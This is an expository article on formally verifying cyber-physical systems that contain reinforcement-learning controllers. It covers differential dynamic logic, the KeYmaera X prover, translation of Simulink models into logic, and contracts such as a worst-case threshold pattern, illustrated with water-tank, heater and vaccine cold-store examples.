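# Proving the safety of cyber-physical systems with reinforcement-learning controllers by means of contracts

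## Learning controllers in physical systems and what a safety proof requires

A cyber-physical system is a machine or plant controlled by software, such as a car with automatic braking, a factory robot, or the pumps of a water supply. Some of these systems now contain a component that has learned how to act by reinforcement learning, which works by trial and error. Such a component can save energy or time in ways that no engineer thought of, but nobody can tell by inspecting it what it will do in every situation, and a wrong action can injure a worker or leave a town without water. Researchers, mainly at the University of Münster, have worked since 2021 on a way to prove such systems safe. In the proof, they replace the learned component with a contract, a formula that describes the safe actions, and show that the system stays safe with any component that follows the contract. While the system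 runs, a check derived from the same formula stops actions that would violate the contract.

Such a proof is about a hybrid system, whose state changes both in discrete steps and continuously. A water tank with a pump is about the simplest example. People draw water from the tank at a rate d, and the pump adds water at a rate p when it runs (both in metres of water level per minute, so that the shape of the tank does not matter). The level h follows the differential equation h' = q − d, where h' is the rate at which h changes and q is the current inflow, either p or 0. The level changes smoothly, but the inflow jumps because the software reads the level only every few minutes and switches the pump on or off at that moment. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) treats this mixture of discrete and continuous change as the basis of all models of cyber-physical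 systems.

Combining software with physics also creates mistakes that an engineer will miss by examining only one of the two. Suppose the software reads a tank level just above the permitted minimum, so it leaves the pump off and checks again five minutes later. By then, the tank has been below the minimum for nearly all of those five minutes.

### Why training and simulation leave a gap

A reinforcement-learning agent (the learning agent) receives a description of the current state, such as the water level and the time of day, and chooses an action, such as switching the pump off. It then receives a number, the reward, which might rise with the water delivered and fall with the electricity used, and the cycle repeats from the new state. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. Training adjusts the policy so that the total reward grows on average, by making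 actions with good outcomes more likely and those with bad outcomes less likely. In the systems considered here, the agent decides at fixed intervals, whose length is the sample time, T_S.

Subtracting a large penalty from the reward whenever the tank runs low discourages unsafe behaviour but does not guarantee safety, as Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*. Suppose the penalty is 1,000 points, and leaving the pump off in a certain state empties the tank once in 100,000 times. This risk lowers the reward by 0.01 points on average. If leaving the pump off saves electricity worth 0.02 points, the policy with the best average reward takes the risk. A larger penalty shifts the break-even point, but with any finite penalty, that policy still takes the risk if the probability of emptying the tank is small enough. The agent also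 has to estimate all this from experience, and its estimate includes no data from states that never came up in training.

Simulating the finished agent gives only limited evidence that it is safe. Ten thousand independent runs without an accident are still compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with an accident in one run out of about 3,300. Even that figure holds only if the simulator produces dangerous situations as often as the world does. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) analysed two neural networks that had learned to drive a car on a highway in a benchmark's own simulator. They found numerous situations in which the networks act unsafely, and they found that the simulator did not match the benchmark's written specification of the task. They also note that a mathematical analysis of a network can expose unsafe behaviour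 that no test in the simulator reveals, because the simulator cannot produce the situation. The review *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* states more generally that reinforcement learning lacks safety guarantees both during learning and in deployment.

### Exploring the states or proving a theorem

Formal verification aims at a statement about all behaviours of a model instead of a sample. Much of it works by exploration, in which a model checker searches the states that the system can reach for an unsafe one. This is attractive because the search is automatic once somebody has written the model and the property. But the number of states multiplies with every component (ten components with ten states each have ten billion joint states), and a water level can take infinitely many values. The University of Münster's *Safe Integration of Learning In Autonomous cyber-physical Systems (Safe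 ILIAS)*, a project with German public funding from 2024 to 2027, starts from the problem that the state space is often too large to explore fully.

Reachability analysis handles continuous quantities by computing with sets. Starting from the set of all possible initial levels, the tool computes a somewhat too large set that is certain to contain every level the tank can have during the next short time step, then does the same for each following step. If none of these sets touches the unsafe region, the system is safe up to the time at which the computation stops. *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability* (Qian and Platzer, 2026) defines the problem as enclosing all solutions over a time horizon from 0 to some finite T. The highly scalable tools also work only for restricted kinds of dynamics, as Kekatos, Forets and Frehse report in *Constructing Verification Models of Nonlinear Simulink Systems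 via Syntactic Hybridization*. The tools are intricate numerical programs, and while building a checker for their results, Qian and Platzer found soundness bugs in two implementations, which can let a false enclosure pass as a correct one. Their checker turns the output of a reachability tool into a logical proof, so exploration and proof can be combined.

Deductive verification treats safety as a theorem to be proved. A proof by induction over the passes of the control loop covers runs of any length, and if the pump rate appears in it as a symbol, it also covers pumps of any rate. Prebet and colleagues count the unlimited time horizon among the major advantages over many reachability-based analyses. However, someone has to write down what the system should satisfy and find the idea that makes the induction work, which the University of Münster says takes "tremendous effort and expertise".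 Reducing that effort is the stated aim of the Münster project.

### Differential dynamic logic

Stating the theorems requires a language that can describe both software and physics. Platzer published such a language, differential dynamic logic (dL), in 2008. Its models are hybrid programs, which are short programs that can include differential equations as instructions. Hybrid programs use the following building blocks.

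| Notation | What happens | Example from the tank |
|---|---|---|
| `x := e` | x takes the value of the expression e at once | `q := 0` switches the pump off |
| `x := *` | x takes an arbitrary real value | `q := *` stands for an inflow about which nothing is known |
| `?Q` | the run continues if Q is true; otherwise it does not count | `?h ≥ m` keeps only runs with the level at or above m |
| `α ∪ β` | either α or β runs | `q := p ∪ q := 0` |
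| `α; β` | α runs, then β | `q := 0; c := 0` |
| `α*` | α runs any number of times, possibly none | one pass for every decision of the controller |
| `{x' = f(x) & Q}` | x follows the differential equation for any length of time, possibly none, while Q stays true | `{h' = q − d, c' = 1 & c ≤ T_S}` |

The condition Q in the last row is the evolution domain. In the example, the clock c runs at rate 1, and the domain `c ≤ T_S` stops the physics after at most one sample time so that the software can run.

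Several of these instructions allow more than one outcome, without assigning probabilities. The assignment `q := *` can give q any value. Modellers use such assignments for whatever they do not know or do not want to fix, such as the behaviour of other vehicles, and narrow the possible values with tests. For example, `q := *; ?(0 ≤ q ∧ q ≤ p)` means "some inflow between 0 and p". Ordinary program constructs can be built by combining these instructions. "If Q then α else β", for example, is `(?Q; α) ∪ (?¬Q; β)`, where only one of the two tests can succeed.

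Statements about programs use the box modality. The formula `[α]P` is true in a state if P is true after every run of α that begins there. "After" sounds weaker than it is. A differential equation may stop at any moment and a loop after any pass, so if the physics is the last part of the loop, every instant of physical time is the end of some run, and P has to hold at all of them. A safety claim then has the form

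```
precondition → [program] postcondition
```

which means that if the precondition holds at the start, the postcondition holds after every run. A formula is valid if it is true in all states, whatever values the variables have. Validity of the safety formula is what a safety proof has to establish.

A careless model can be safe only because it excludes the unsafe runs. Runs that fail a test do not count, so `[?false]P` is true for every P. An evolution domain can cause the same problem. If the modeller of the tank had written `c ≤ T_S ∧ h ≥ m` as the evolution domain, the level in the model could never fall below m during the flow. The safety formula would then be easy to prove, but the real tank could still run dry. Platzer's standard example, a bouncing ball, can use the domain x ≥ 0 for its height x because a floor stops the ball, whereas nothing similar stops the water level from falling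 below m.

### The loop invariant

Here is a model of the tank with a conventional controller instead of a learning agent. The top line describes the software, and the line below it describes the physics.

```
( ( q := p  ∪  (?h ≥ m + d·T_S; q := 0) );  c := 0;
  {h' = q − d, c' = 1 & c ≤ T_S} )*
```

The controller may run the pump at any time, but it may switch the pump off only if the tank holds enough water above the minimum level m to meet demand for one full sample time. With a minimum of 1 metre, a demand that lowers the level by 2 centimetres a minute and a reading every 5 minutes, the required reserve is 10 centimetres and the threshold for switching off is 1.10 metres. The precondition is `h ≥ m ∧ p ≥ d ∧ d ≥ 0 ∧ T_S > 0`, which requires that the level is acceptable at the start and that the pump can keep pace with the demand. The postcondition is `h ≥ m`.

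Nobody can try out all numbers of passes through the loop. The way around this is a loop invariant, a formula J that is true at the start and that every pass preserves. The proof rule that Platzer gives for loops reduces the safety formula to three obligations, written here with α for the body of the loop:

```
precondition → J
J → [α] J
J → postcondition
```

For the tank, the precondition itself can serve as J. J then holds at the start, and it implies the postcondition because it includes `h ≥ m`. It remains to show that one pass preserves J. The constants p, d, m and T_S do not change, so this only requires proving that `h ≥ m` still holds after the pass.

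The axioms of dL take the loop body apart instruction by instruction. For a choice, `[α ∪ β]P` is equivalent to `[α]P ∧ [β]P`, so both branches need a proof. A test in front of a branch becomes an assumption of that branch, and an assignment becomes a substitution. The differential equation has a simple solution, h + (q − d)·t after t minutes, and since the clock started at 0, the evolution domain contributes the fact that t is at most T_S. Two statements of plain arithmetic remain, for all t between 0 and T_S:

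- With the pump on, `h + (p − d)·t ≥ m`. This follows from h ≥ m and p ≥ d.
- With the pump off, `h − d·t ≥ m`. The test supplied h ≥ m + d·T_S, and d·t is at most d·T_S.

This completes the proof for runs of any length and for every pump that can meet the demand. Without the test in the program, the statement for the switched-off pump would have to be proved from h ≥ m alone. That statement is false if h = m and any water flows out, and the proof goal that remains open shows that the reserve is missing.

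The tank's invariant is hardly more than the safety property itself. Often the property alone is not enough, as Platzer's bouncing ball shows. The ball falls from height H, and the claim is that its height x stays between 0 and H. This claim fails as an invariant because it allows a ball at height H to be moving upwards, which would put it above H a moment later. Platzer instead uses `2gx = 2gH − v² ∧ x ≥ 0`, where v is the velocity and g the acceleration due to gravity. The equation expresses conservation of energy. It implies x ≤ H because v² is never negative, and it survives a bounce without loss because reversing the sign of v leaves v² unchanged. It also holds during the flight, which can be proved without solving the differential equation by checking that both sides change at the same rate, 2gv. Platzer calls this technique a differential invariant, and it is indispensable for systems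 whose differential equations have no closed-form solution.

Nondeterministic assignment allows a proof to cover controllers that nobody has written yet. Prebet and colleagues illustrate this with a toy car at position x > 0 that must stay at positive positions and whose controller sets the velocity v directly, at least once every T seconds:

```
( v := *;  ?(x + T·v > 0);  t := 0;
  {x' = v, t' = 1 & t ≤ T} )*
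```

The invariant is `T > 0 ∧ x > 0`. During one pass, the car moves in a straight line from x towards x + T·v. Both positions are positive, so every position between them is too. The program doesn't specify a particular controller, so the proof holds for any controller that picks a velocity v with x + T·v > 0, whether an engineer programmed it or it learned by trial and error.

In principle, one could write a learning agent into the program in full, with every number it has learned, but the result can be very large. ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for aircraft, takes its decisions from a computed policy table. According to Platzer, writing it out explicitly would have produced a hybrid program with about half a trillion cases. The researchers who verified ACAS X instead did a general symbolic proof and compared it with the table separately.

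### What KeYmaera X does and what the user does

KeYmaera X, developed by Platzer and colleagues, is a theorem prover for dL. It automatically carries out the decomposition shown for the tank, proposes invariants, tests candidates for differential invariants, and passes the remaining arithmetic to an outside solver, Mathematica or Z3. A small core, which had fewer than 2,000 lines of code in 2019, checks every proof step. The search procedures and the user interface lie outside the core, so a bug in them can prevent a proof but cannot make the core accept a false one. However, a proof also relies on the arithmetic solver being correct, unless the user has KeYmaera X check separate certificates, which works for problems of medium complexity.

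Platzer cites a result that dL can prove every true invariant of a differential equation if the invariant is a formula of real arithmetic. Real arithmetic is decidable, which means that an algorithm can settle any such formula, but its running time can grow doubly exponentially with the number of alternations between "for all" and "there exists" in the formula. In practice, a proof gets stuck because nobody has found the right J or because the arithmetic takes too long, and then a person has to help.

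*Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) gives a recent example of that help, for a vehicle model in connection with the driving software Autoware. The proof starts from a loop invariant with several parts. Once the case distinctions were in place, the automatic tactic for differential invariants handled most of these parts. Two parts needed further case distinctions by the sign of a variable and some algebra by hand. The researchers also had to redo all the existing proofs for the model from scratch, because those proofs relied on tactics that recent releases of KeYmaera X no longer offer.

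No prover can supply a model that fits the world. Platzer remarks that renaming the file `bouncing-ball.kyx` to `car.kyx` and proving it does not make any car safer. The file is not a good model of a real ball either, because its ball bounces without losing energy.

### Who built the method

Platzer's logic and prover come from Carnegie Mellon University and, more recently, the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. The method for learning agents grew out of separate work on Simulink, a tool in which engineers draw control systems as block diagrams. In 2018 Timm Liebrenz, then a doctoral student in Berlin, and his coauthors Paula Herber and Sabine Glesner published a translation from Simulink models to dL. In 2019 they added hybrid contracts, which are pairs of dL formulas that state what a Simulink component assumes and what it guarantees. These contracts make it possible to verify a large model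 piece by piece.

By 2021 the work had moved to Münster, where *Formal Verification of Intelligent Hybrid Systems that are Modeled with Simulink* (Adelt, Liebrenz and Herber, 2021) extended the translation and the contracts to learning agents. *Reusable Contracts for Safe Integration of Reinforcement Learning in Hybrid Systems* (Adelt, Brettschneider and Herber, 2022) turned recurring contracts into reusable patterns. In 2024 the Münster group extended the patterns to resilience, meaning guarantees that still hold under failures and disturbances. In a side branch of this work, *Defining Contracts for Autonomous Hybrid Systems in Structured Natural Language* (Adelt, Farrell and colleagues, 2025) derives contracts from requirements written in restricted English. Julius Adelt's doctoral thesis is titled *Reusable Abstractions for Deductive Verification of Autonomous Hybrid Systems* (2026), and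 the university announced its public defence for 22 June 2026. The translator is open source, and the University of Münster provides it, along with many of the models and proofs, on its page *Service-oriented Abstraction and Verification of Hybrid Simulink Models with Simulink2dL*.

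## Translating a Simulink model with a learning agent into logic

Engineers seldom write hybrid programs. Many work in Simulink, a MathWorks product that lets them run a block diagram as a simulation. *SimuAgent* (2026) cites a MathWorks figure of over five million engineers who rely on it for cars, aircraft and energy systems. To prove anything about a Simulink model in KeYmaera X, someone first has to translate it into dL. The proof is then about the translation, so a translation error can make the proof worthless.

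### Blocks, signals and the RL Agent block

A Simulink model consists of blocks connected by lines. Each line carries a signal, a value that can change over time, from the output of one block to the input of another. A Gain block multiplies its input by a constant, a Sum block adds or subtracts its inputs, and a Switch block passes on one of two inputs depending on a third. An engineer can group blocks into a subsystem, which looks like a single block from outside.

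Discrete blocks update their output only at multiples of their sample time and hold it constant in between. The Unit Delay block, for example, outputs the value its input had one sample time earlier. Continuous blocks can change their output at any moment. The most important is the Integrator, which accumulates its input over time. If its input is the net flow into a tank, its output is the water level.

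MathWorks also sells the Reinforcement Learning Toolbox, which adds an RL Agent block. The block receives an observation, a reward and a signal that marks the end of a training episode, and it outputs an action. It runs at discrete time steps and holds the action constant between them. The rest of the diagram is the environment in which the agent trains. A team that trains an agent in Simulink therefore already has a model of the physical system and can use it as the starting point for a proof.

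### Why a simulation model is not yet a formal model

A proof needs an exact meaning for every block. MathWorks describes the blocks in its documentation, but Ishii, Tomita and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Precise Conformance Testing of Simulink Model Checkers*, note that corner cases often remain unclear and that no semantics covers every element of Simulink. One of their examples is the Product block. If it multiplies the 8-bit integers 127 and 2, the result is −2 with one setting and 127 with another. (The correct product, 254, is too large for a signed 8-bit integer.)

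Writing the dL model by hand takes skills that few engineering teams have. Adelt and colleagues observe that industrial design processes often produce no formal description. According to *Verse* (2026), an article about a Python-based verification tool, a primary reason few engineers use hybrid-system verification is that they have to translate designs by hand into special modelling languages. They also have to update a handwritten model whenever the diagram changes, which is easy to forget.

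### From blocks to a hybrid program

Liebrenz, Herber and Glesner (2018) automated the translation in *Deductive Verification of Hybrid Control Systems Modeled in Simulink with KeYmaera X*. Their method, Simulink2dL, supports a large subset of Simulink, including discrete and continuous blocks. They applied it to a temperature control system and to an industrial model of a device that warns of nearby objects.

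A Simulink model of a room with an electric heater illustrates the main rules. An Integrator block outputs the room temperature y. A Zero-Order Hold block reads y every T_S minutes and holds the reading s until the next one. A Switch block outputs u, which equals the heating rate r if s is below 20 degrees and 0 otherwise. A Sum block subtracts the rate of heat loss l from u and sends the result to the Integrator.

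| Part of the Simulink model | Counterpart in dL |
|---|---|
| Zero-Order Hold (discrete block) | the assignment `s := y` |
| Switch | the conditional `if (s < 20) { u := r } else { u := 0 }` |
| Sum | the expression `u − l`, used wherever the signal goes |
| Integrator | the differential equation `y' = u − l` |
| Sample time | a clock c with `c' = 1`, which returns to 0 after each reading |
| The running simulation | a loop around everything, `( ... )*` |

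Put together, these pieces give the following program:

```
( if (c ≥ T_S) { s := y; c := 0 };
  if (s < 20) { u := r } else { u := 0 };
  {y' = u − l, c' = 1 & c ≤ T_S} )*
```

The first line has no "else" part, so it does nothing if the clock has not yet reached T_S. If the precondition sets c to T_S, the first reading happens at the start.

The instructions have to follow the order of the signal flow. If the Switch came before the reading, the heater could run for a whole sample time on an outdated temperature. In Simulink, the lines between the blocks determine this order, but in a hybrid program it has to be explicit.

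A Switch needs more care if its control signal is continuous. Suppose the Switch used y directly instead of the reading s. The temperature could then pass 20 degrees while the differential equation is running, and a conditional placed before the equation would not notice. The dL model needs two differential equations, each with its own evolution domain:

```
{y' = r − l & y ≤ 20}  ∪  {y' = −l & y ≥ 20}
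```

The first equation has to stop at 20 degrees, and time can continue only under the second one if the temperature is to rise further. (If r is larger than l, as it must be for the room to warm up, the model reaches 20 degrees and then cannot leave it in either direction. An engineer would normally use two different temperatures for switching on and off.)

### Why the model cannot miss a decision

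The clock appears in two conditions, `c ≥ T_S` in the first line and `c ≤ T_S` in the evolution domain. Suppose T_S is 5 minutes and the controller has just taken a reading, so c is 0. In one of the possible runs, the differential equation stops after 2 minutes. When the loop starts again, `c ≥ 5` is false, so the controller keeps its old reading and the physics continues from c = 2. Once c reaches 5, the evolution domain prevents time from advancing until the loop runs again, takes a new reading and resets the clock.

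Without the evolution domain, the differential equation could run from c = 2 to c = 40. The heater would then run for 40 minutes on one reading, and no useful bound on the temperature would be provable. Without the condition `c ≥ T_S`, the controller in the model could take readings early, at any time. The tank program in the previous section allows such early decisions because its controller decides in every pass of the loop. A proof for that program also covers a controller with a fixed period, but it has to account for behaviour that the Simulink model does not have.

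The exact timing makes the loop invariant a little harder to find, because the loop can restart in the middle of a sample interval and the invariant has to be true then as well. For example, a system might need enough reserve for 5 minutes right after a decision. Two minutes later, it has used some of that reserve, but it only needs enough for the remaining 3. The invariant therefore usually has to contain the remaining time, T_S − c.

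In this program c never exceeds T_S, so `c ≥ T_S` means the same as `c = T_S`. The inequality is useful when a model allows late decisions. If a diagram contains blocks with different sample times, the simplest solution is to give each sample time its own clock and its own bound in the evolution domain.

An evolution domain can make an unsafe system look safe by excluding runs, as the previous section showed. This one excludes only runs in which the controller misses its scheduled time. The proof therefore assumes that the computer running the controller keeps to the schedule, and someone has to make sure that it does.

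### Adding the learning agent

The RL Agent block does not fit these rules. Its output comes from a learned policy, for which there is no short, fixed expression to put into an assignment. Adelt and colleagues extended the translation to such agents in 2021, and the University of Münster lists the extended tool under the name SimulinkRL2dL. In the translated model, the agent may choose any action that passes a test:

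```
if (c ≥ T_S) { a := *; ?(C(o, a)); c := 0 }
```

Here a is the action, o is the observation, and C is a placeholder for the agent's contract. The reward is not needed because it affects only how the agent learns and has no direct effect on the physical system.

A complete safety claim for a Simulink model with one learning agent has this form:

```
precondition →
[ ( sensor blocks;
    if (c ≥ T_S) { a := *; ?(C(o, a)); c := 0 };
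    other discrete blocks;
    {x' = f(x, a), c' = 1 & c ≤ T_S} )* ] postcondition
```

The sensor blocks compute the observation, the agent chooses an action if one is due, and the other discrete blocks turn this action into commands for pumps or motors. The variable x stands for all continuous quantities, such as water levels or positions, and f gives their rates of change. For a tank, f would be the inflow minus the demand.

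A proof of this formula covers every agent that keeps the contract, even one that is still learning, so retraining the agent doesn't require a new proof. However, the test can make a model look safer than it is. If no action satisfies C in some state, the agent cannot act, and the evolution domain prevents time from passing. The model then has no further behaviour and so cannot become unsafe, but the real plant would keep running. A useful contract therefore has to permit at least one action in every state where the agent might have to decide.

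### What can go wrong between the diagram and the proof

The translator is software and can contain errors. KeYmaera X checks every proof step in a small core, and *HHLPy* (2022) reports that the proof assistants Isabelle and Coq can check its proofs independently. If the translator got a sign wrong in a Sum block, these checks would not reveal it, and the result would be a correct proof about a different system. Nor can anyone fully prove such a translator correct, because Simulink has no complete formal definition to compare it with. Liebrenz and colleagues describe their generated models as compact and comprehensible, which at least makes it practical for an engineer to compare a model with the diagram.

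Systematic testing can also find translation errors. Ishii and colleagues built models with a single block each, ran them in Simulink, and checked whether two verification tools predicted exactly the output that Simulink produced. One of these tools translates Simulink blocks into logical formulas for an automatic solver. The tests helped the researchers fix many bugs in that translation, which then passed every test for the ten block types they examined. Their experience suggests that even basic blocks are easy to translate wrongly. They did not test Simulink2dL, but similar tests could be useful for it.

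dL and Simulink also represent numbers differently. *Chemical Case Studies in KeYmaera X* (2022) explains that a state in dL assigns a real number to every variable. Simulink by default uses 64-bit floating-point numbers, which have limited precision. For a temperature around 20 degrees, a single rounding error is smaller than 0.00000000000001 degrees, which hardly matters if the contract includes a safety margin. However, rounding errors can change the result of a comparison. In 64-bit arithmetic, adding 0.1 ten times gives slightly less than 1, so a program that kept time this way would find the condition `c ≥ 1` false and act one step late. Integer overflow can cause much larger errors. For example, the product of 127 and 2 does not fit in a signed 8-bit integer, whose maximum is 127. A proof in real arithmetic does not rule out such overflows, so engineers need to check for them separately.

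Simulink solves differential equations approximately, in small time steps, whereas dL uses the exact solution at every instant. Take a quantity y that starts at 1 and follows y' = −y. It falls towards 0 but never reaches it. Euler's method, the simplest approximation, follows the initial slope for the whole step, so with an (unreasonably long) step of 3 seconds it arrives at −2. A simulation can therefore show a violation that the exact system does not have, and it can also miss a real one between two steps. If the equations describe the plant well, the exact solution is the better guide to what the plant does. For the controller, the simulation is the better guide, because the real controller also uses floating-point numbers.

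Some models also contain blocks that the translator does not support, such as S-functions, which let engineers put their own program code into a Simulink block. Engineers can replace such a block with a contract, much as with the learning agent, and verify separately that the block satisfies it. This only works if somebody can establish what the block does.

Even after a perfect translation, the model's safety properties still have to be proved. The University of Münster's *SoVer-HySiM* project page lists translated models and the properties to prove. For the temperature control system with concrete values, it provides a proof that the temperature stays in range but none that the controller avoids rapid switching. The page divides an infusion pump, which delivers drugs to a patient, into several models, including the controller, the pump and the power source. This division keeps the individual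 proofs manageable.

### Other ways to verify Simulink models

MathWorks' own verification tool, Simulink Design Verifier, checks discrete models automatically. It is designed to interpret numbers exactly as the simulator does, so it can in principle find overflows and rounding problems that a proof in dL misses. In tests by Ishii and colleagues, its results matched the simulation in 94 per cent of cases for the 2020 version and 96 per cent for the 2025 version. Some of the failures were timeouts or error messages rather than wrong answers. *A Methodology for Developing a Verifiable Aircraft Engine Controller from Formal Requirements* (2021) describes several translations into the languages of other verification tools, such as UCLID and Boogie, which also handle only discrete-time diagrams. These tools suit control software on its own, but they cannot show what a tank does between two readings.

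For continuous behaviour, some translators convert Simulink diagrams into the input format of SpaceEx, a reachability analysis tool. The result is a network of hybrid automata, which are state machines with differential equations attached to their states. A translator from 2016 preserves the names and positions of the blocks, so that users can easily compare the result with the diagram. For blocks it does not support, it leaves placeholders that users have to fill in by hand. At that time, SpaceEx could only handle dynamics that were piecewise affine, meaning linear plus a constant on each piece. Kekatos and colleagues extended the approach to models with nonlinear components.

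The approach closest to Simulink2dL translates Simulink models into hybrid CSP, a language for processes that exchange messages and follow differential equations. Hybrid CSP has a logic that, like dL, can be used to prove properties of runs of any length. The prover in *HHLPy* handles programs without communication between processes. It can finish a proof automatically, but here too the user must first supply the invariants, along with the rules for the differential equations. As of 2024, neither this translation nor the SpaceEx translator from 2016 supported learning agents.

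## Contracts that stand in for the learning agent

In the translated Simulink model, only the test `?(C(o, a))` on the observation o and the action a describes the learning agent's behaviour. The engineer who writes the contract C has to make it strict enough for the system to be safe and loose enough for the agent to do useful work.

### Assumptions and guarantees

A hybrid contract is a pair of dL formulas, hc = (φ_in, φ_out). The formula φ_in states what a component assumes about its inputs. The formula φ_out states what the component guarantees about its outputs and about the trajectories of its continuous quantities. The component owes the guarantee only if the assumption holds, so proving that an ordinary component keeps its contract means proving

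```
φ_in → [component] φ_out
```

Meyer first proposed contracts of this kind in software engineering, according to *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts* (2021). A function that computes square roots may assume that its input is not negative and guarantee that its output squared equals the input. The rest of the program needs only the final result, but in a physical system the values in between matter too. An oven can be at the right temperature at the start and end of an hour and still burn the bread in between, so φ_out also covers trajectories.

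Consider a cold store for vaccines that must not get warmer than 8 degrees. Every 5 minutes, a learning agent chooses a cooling rate a between 0 and 0.5 degrees per minute. Heat enters at a rate w, which depends on the weather and on how often people open the door, but which never exceeds 0.2 degrees per minute. The temperature y then follows y' = w − a. Three of the components could have these contracts:

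| Component | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | y is within the measuring range | the reading o equals y |
| Learning agent | o equals y | a is between 0 and 0.5, and y stays at or below 8 until the next decision, however much heat enters within the stated bound |
| Cooling unit | the requested rate is between 0 and 0.5 | the unit cools at the requested rate at every moment until the next request |

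Some other part of the system has to make each assumption true. The sensor's guarantee supplies the agent's assumption, and the agent's guarantee supplies the cooling unit's. But the sensor's own assumption, that the temperature is within its measuring range, depends on what the agent did earlier, so the reasoning looks circular. *Safety by Invariance, Liveness through Refinement* (Takayama, Iovine and colleagues, 2026) deals with a similar circle in controllers with a planning layer above a faster one. The planning layer issues commands at fixed intervals, and the system holds each command constant until the next. Each command depends only on a measurement from the start of its interval, so each interval depends only on earlier ones, and induction over the intervals is enough to prove the whole system correct. The same reasoning applies to the cold store, with the loop invariant as the induction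 hypothesis.

In the workflow that the University of Münster describes for ordinary components, the engineer first proves each component's contract separately in KeYmaera X. The contracts then replace the components in a smaller model of the whole system, and the engineer proves the safety property for that model. This property can serve as the contract of a component in a larger system, and the engineer can reuse a component's proved contract when the component appears in another design. The workflow is the same for a learning agent, except that nobody proves that the agent keeps its contract.

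### Why one proof covers every compliant agent

Replacing the agent with a contract is sound because of how dL defines the meaning of a program. According to *Modeling and Verifying Cyber-Physical Systems with Hybrid Active Objects* (2019), that meaning is a relation between initial and final states, namely the set of all pairs of states such that some run leads from the first to the second. If ⟦β⟧, the set for a program β, is a subset of ⟦γ⟧, then `[γ]P` implies `[β]P`, because γ can reach every final state that β can reach from the same initial state.

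An agent keeps the contract if, in every state in which it has to decide, its action satisfies C. Each of its decisions is then one of the choices that the contract program could have made. Extra choices in one part of the control loop can only add runs to the loop as a whole, so the subset relation carries over to the complete system:

```
⟦agent⟧  ⊆  ⟦a := *; ?(C(o, a))⟧
⟦system with agent⟧  ⊆  ⟦system with contract⟧
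[system with contract] safe  →  [system with agent] safe
```

The rest of the system receives only the agent's action, so how the agent chooses that action makes no difference, even if the choice depends on earlier readings or chance.

The drawback is that the proof must also cover agents that nobody would build. In the cold store, the contract program may alternate for years between 5 minutes of cooling at full power and 5 minutes at the lowest permitted rate. If this could make the store too warm, the proof would fail even if the real agent never behaves that way, and the engineer would have to tighten the contract.

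### What remains outside the proof

The subset argument works only for claims about all runs. Even if some run of the contract program reaches a goal, the agent's own runs may all miss it. The safety proof therefore doesn't show how well the agent does its job. An agent that always cools at full power keeps the store below 8 degrees but wastes electricity and freezes the vaccines. The model doesn't include the reward for saving electricity.

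Takayama and colleagues express this division in terms that go back to Leslie Lamport. A safety property, such as "the store never gets warmer than 8 degrees", requires that something bad never happens, and a finite part of a run is enough to show a violation. A liveness property, such as "after a delivery, the store eventually returns to 5 degrees", requires that something good eventually happens, and no finite part of a run can refute it because the good event may still come. An agent can therefore keep the safety contract forever without returning the store to 5 degrees.

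The proof also does not show that the agent complies with its contract, because KeYmaera X does not analyze the agent. Adelt and colleagues (2025) state that such verification holds "under the assumption that learning components adhere to their contracts". If the agent chooses an action that violates C, the theorem no longer applies to that run. A runtime monitor derived from the same formula is meant to prevent this.

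### The threshold pattern

Finding a suitable C for each system still takes skill. To reduce this work, Adelt and colleagues looked in 2022 for verification problems that recur in systems with learning agents. They provided contract patterns for these problems and indicated how to derive invariants from the patterns. An engineer fills in a pattern with the variables and limits of a particular system instead of inventing a formula. The 2025 work on contracts in restricted English adds templates for such patterns to the existing Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET).

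The University of Münster's list of proofs for the 2022 paper has examples under the headings threshold, range, range recovery and resilience. According to a note on the list, the range and resilience proofs are also threshold proofs, so it makes sense to start with the threshold pattern.

It applies when one safety-critical variable v has to stay on the right side of a limit θ. The property to prove is

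```
precondition → [system] v ~ θ
```

where `~` stands for one of the relations <, ≤, =, ≥ and >. The limit has to hold at every moment although the agent decides only once every T_S, so, as with the water tank, a check of the present value is not enough.

The contract therefore looks ahead. Its main ingredient is the worst-case reaction, wcr, which is the most harmful value that v can reach before the agent's next decision. It depends on the current state s, the chosen action a and the sample time:

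```
C:   wcr(s, a, T_S) ~ θ
```

An action satisfies the contract only if the limit would hold even in the worst case. In the cold store, the worst case is that heat enters at the maximum rate for the whole interval. With W for this maximum rate, A for the maximum cooling rate and L for the temperature limit, the contract becomes

```
0 ≤ a  ∧  a ≤ A  ∧  y + (W − a)·T_S ≤ L
```

With the numbers above, heat can raise the temperature by at most 0.2 · 5 = 1 degree between two decisions. The agent may therefore switch the cooling off at 7 degrees or below. At 7.5 degrees it has to cool by at least 0.1 degrees per minute, and at 8 degrees by at least 0.2. Within these bounds it is free to optimise, for example by cooling more at night, when electricity is cheap, and less during the day.

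The engineer has to supply the worst-case reaction, because the pattern does not. This requires knowing the physics and finding a bound on everything the agent does not control. In the cold store, that bound is W. If a heat wave pushes the heat inflow above W, the store can get too warm even if the agent follows the contract. The proof would still be correct, but its assumptions would no longer hold for the store.

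### From the contract to the loop invariant

The contract concerns the moment of decision, but the loop invariant also has to be true in the middle of an interval, as the previous section explained. For a threshold contract, two changes are enough to obtain the invariant. The time left until the next decision, T_S − c, takes the place of T_S, and the limit itself becomes an additional condition. The cold store then has the invariant

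```
J:   y ≤ L  ∧  y + (W − a)·(T_S − c) ≤ L
```

If the formula used the full sample time, it could become false even though nothing has gone wrong. If the agent switches the cooling off at exactly 7 degrees and heat enters at the maximum rate, the store is at 7.4 degrees two minutes later. The forecast would then be 8.4 degrees instead of the correct 8.

The forecast alone would not be a good invariant either, because it can be within the limit while the vaccines are too warm. If the store were at 9 degrees and the agent had just chosen full cooling, the forecast for 5 minutes later would be 9 − 1.5 = 7.5 degrees, which satisfies the formula. The condition y ≤ L excludes such states and gives the postcondition directly.

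The complete model shows how the pieces fit together:

```
( if (c ≥ T_S) { a := *;
                 ?(0 ≤ a ∧ a ≤ A ∧ y + (W − a)·T_S ≤ L);
                 c := 0 };
  w := *; ?(0 ≤ w ∧ w ≤ W);
  {y' = w − a, c' = 1 & c ≤ T_S} )*
```

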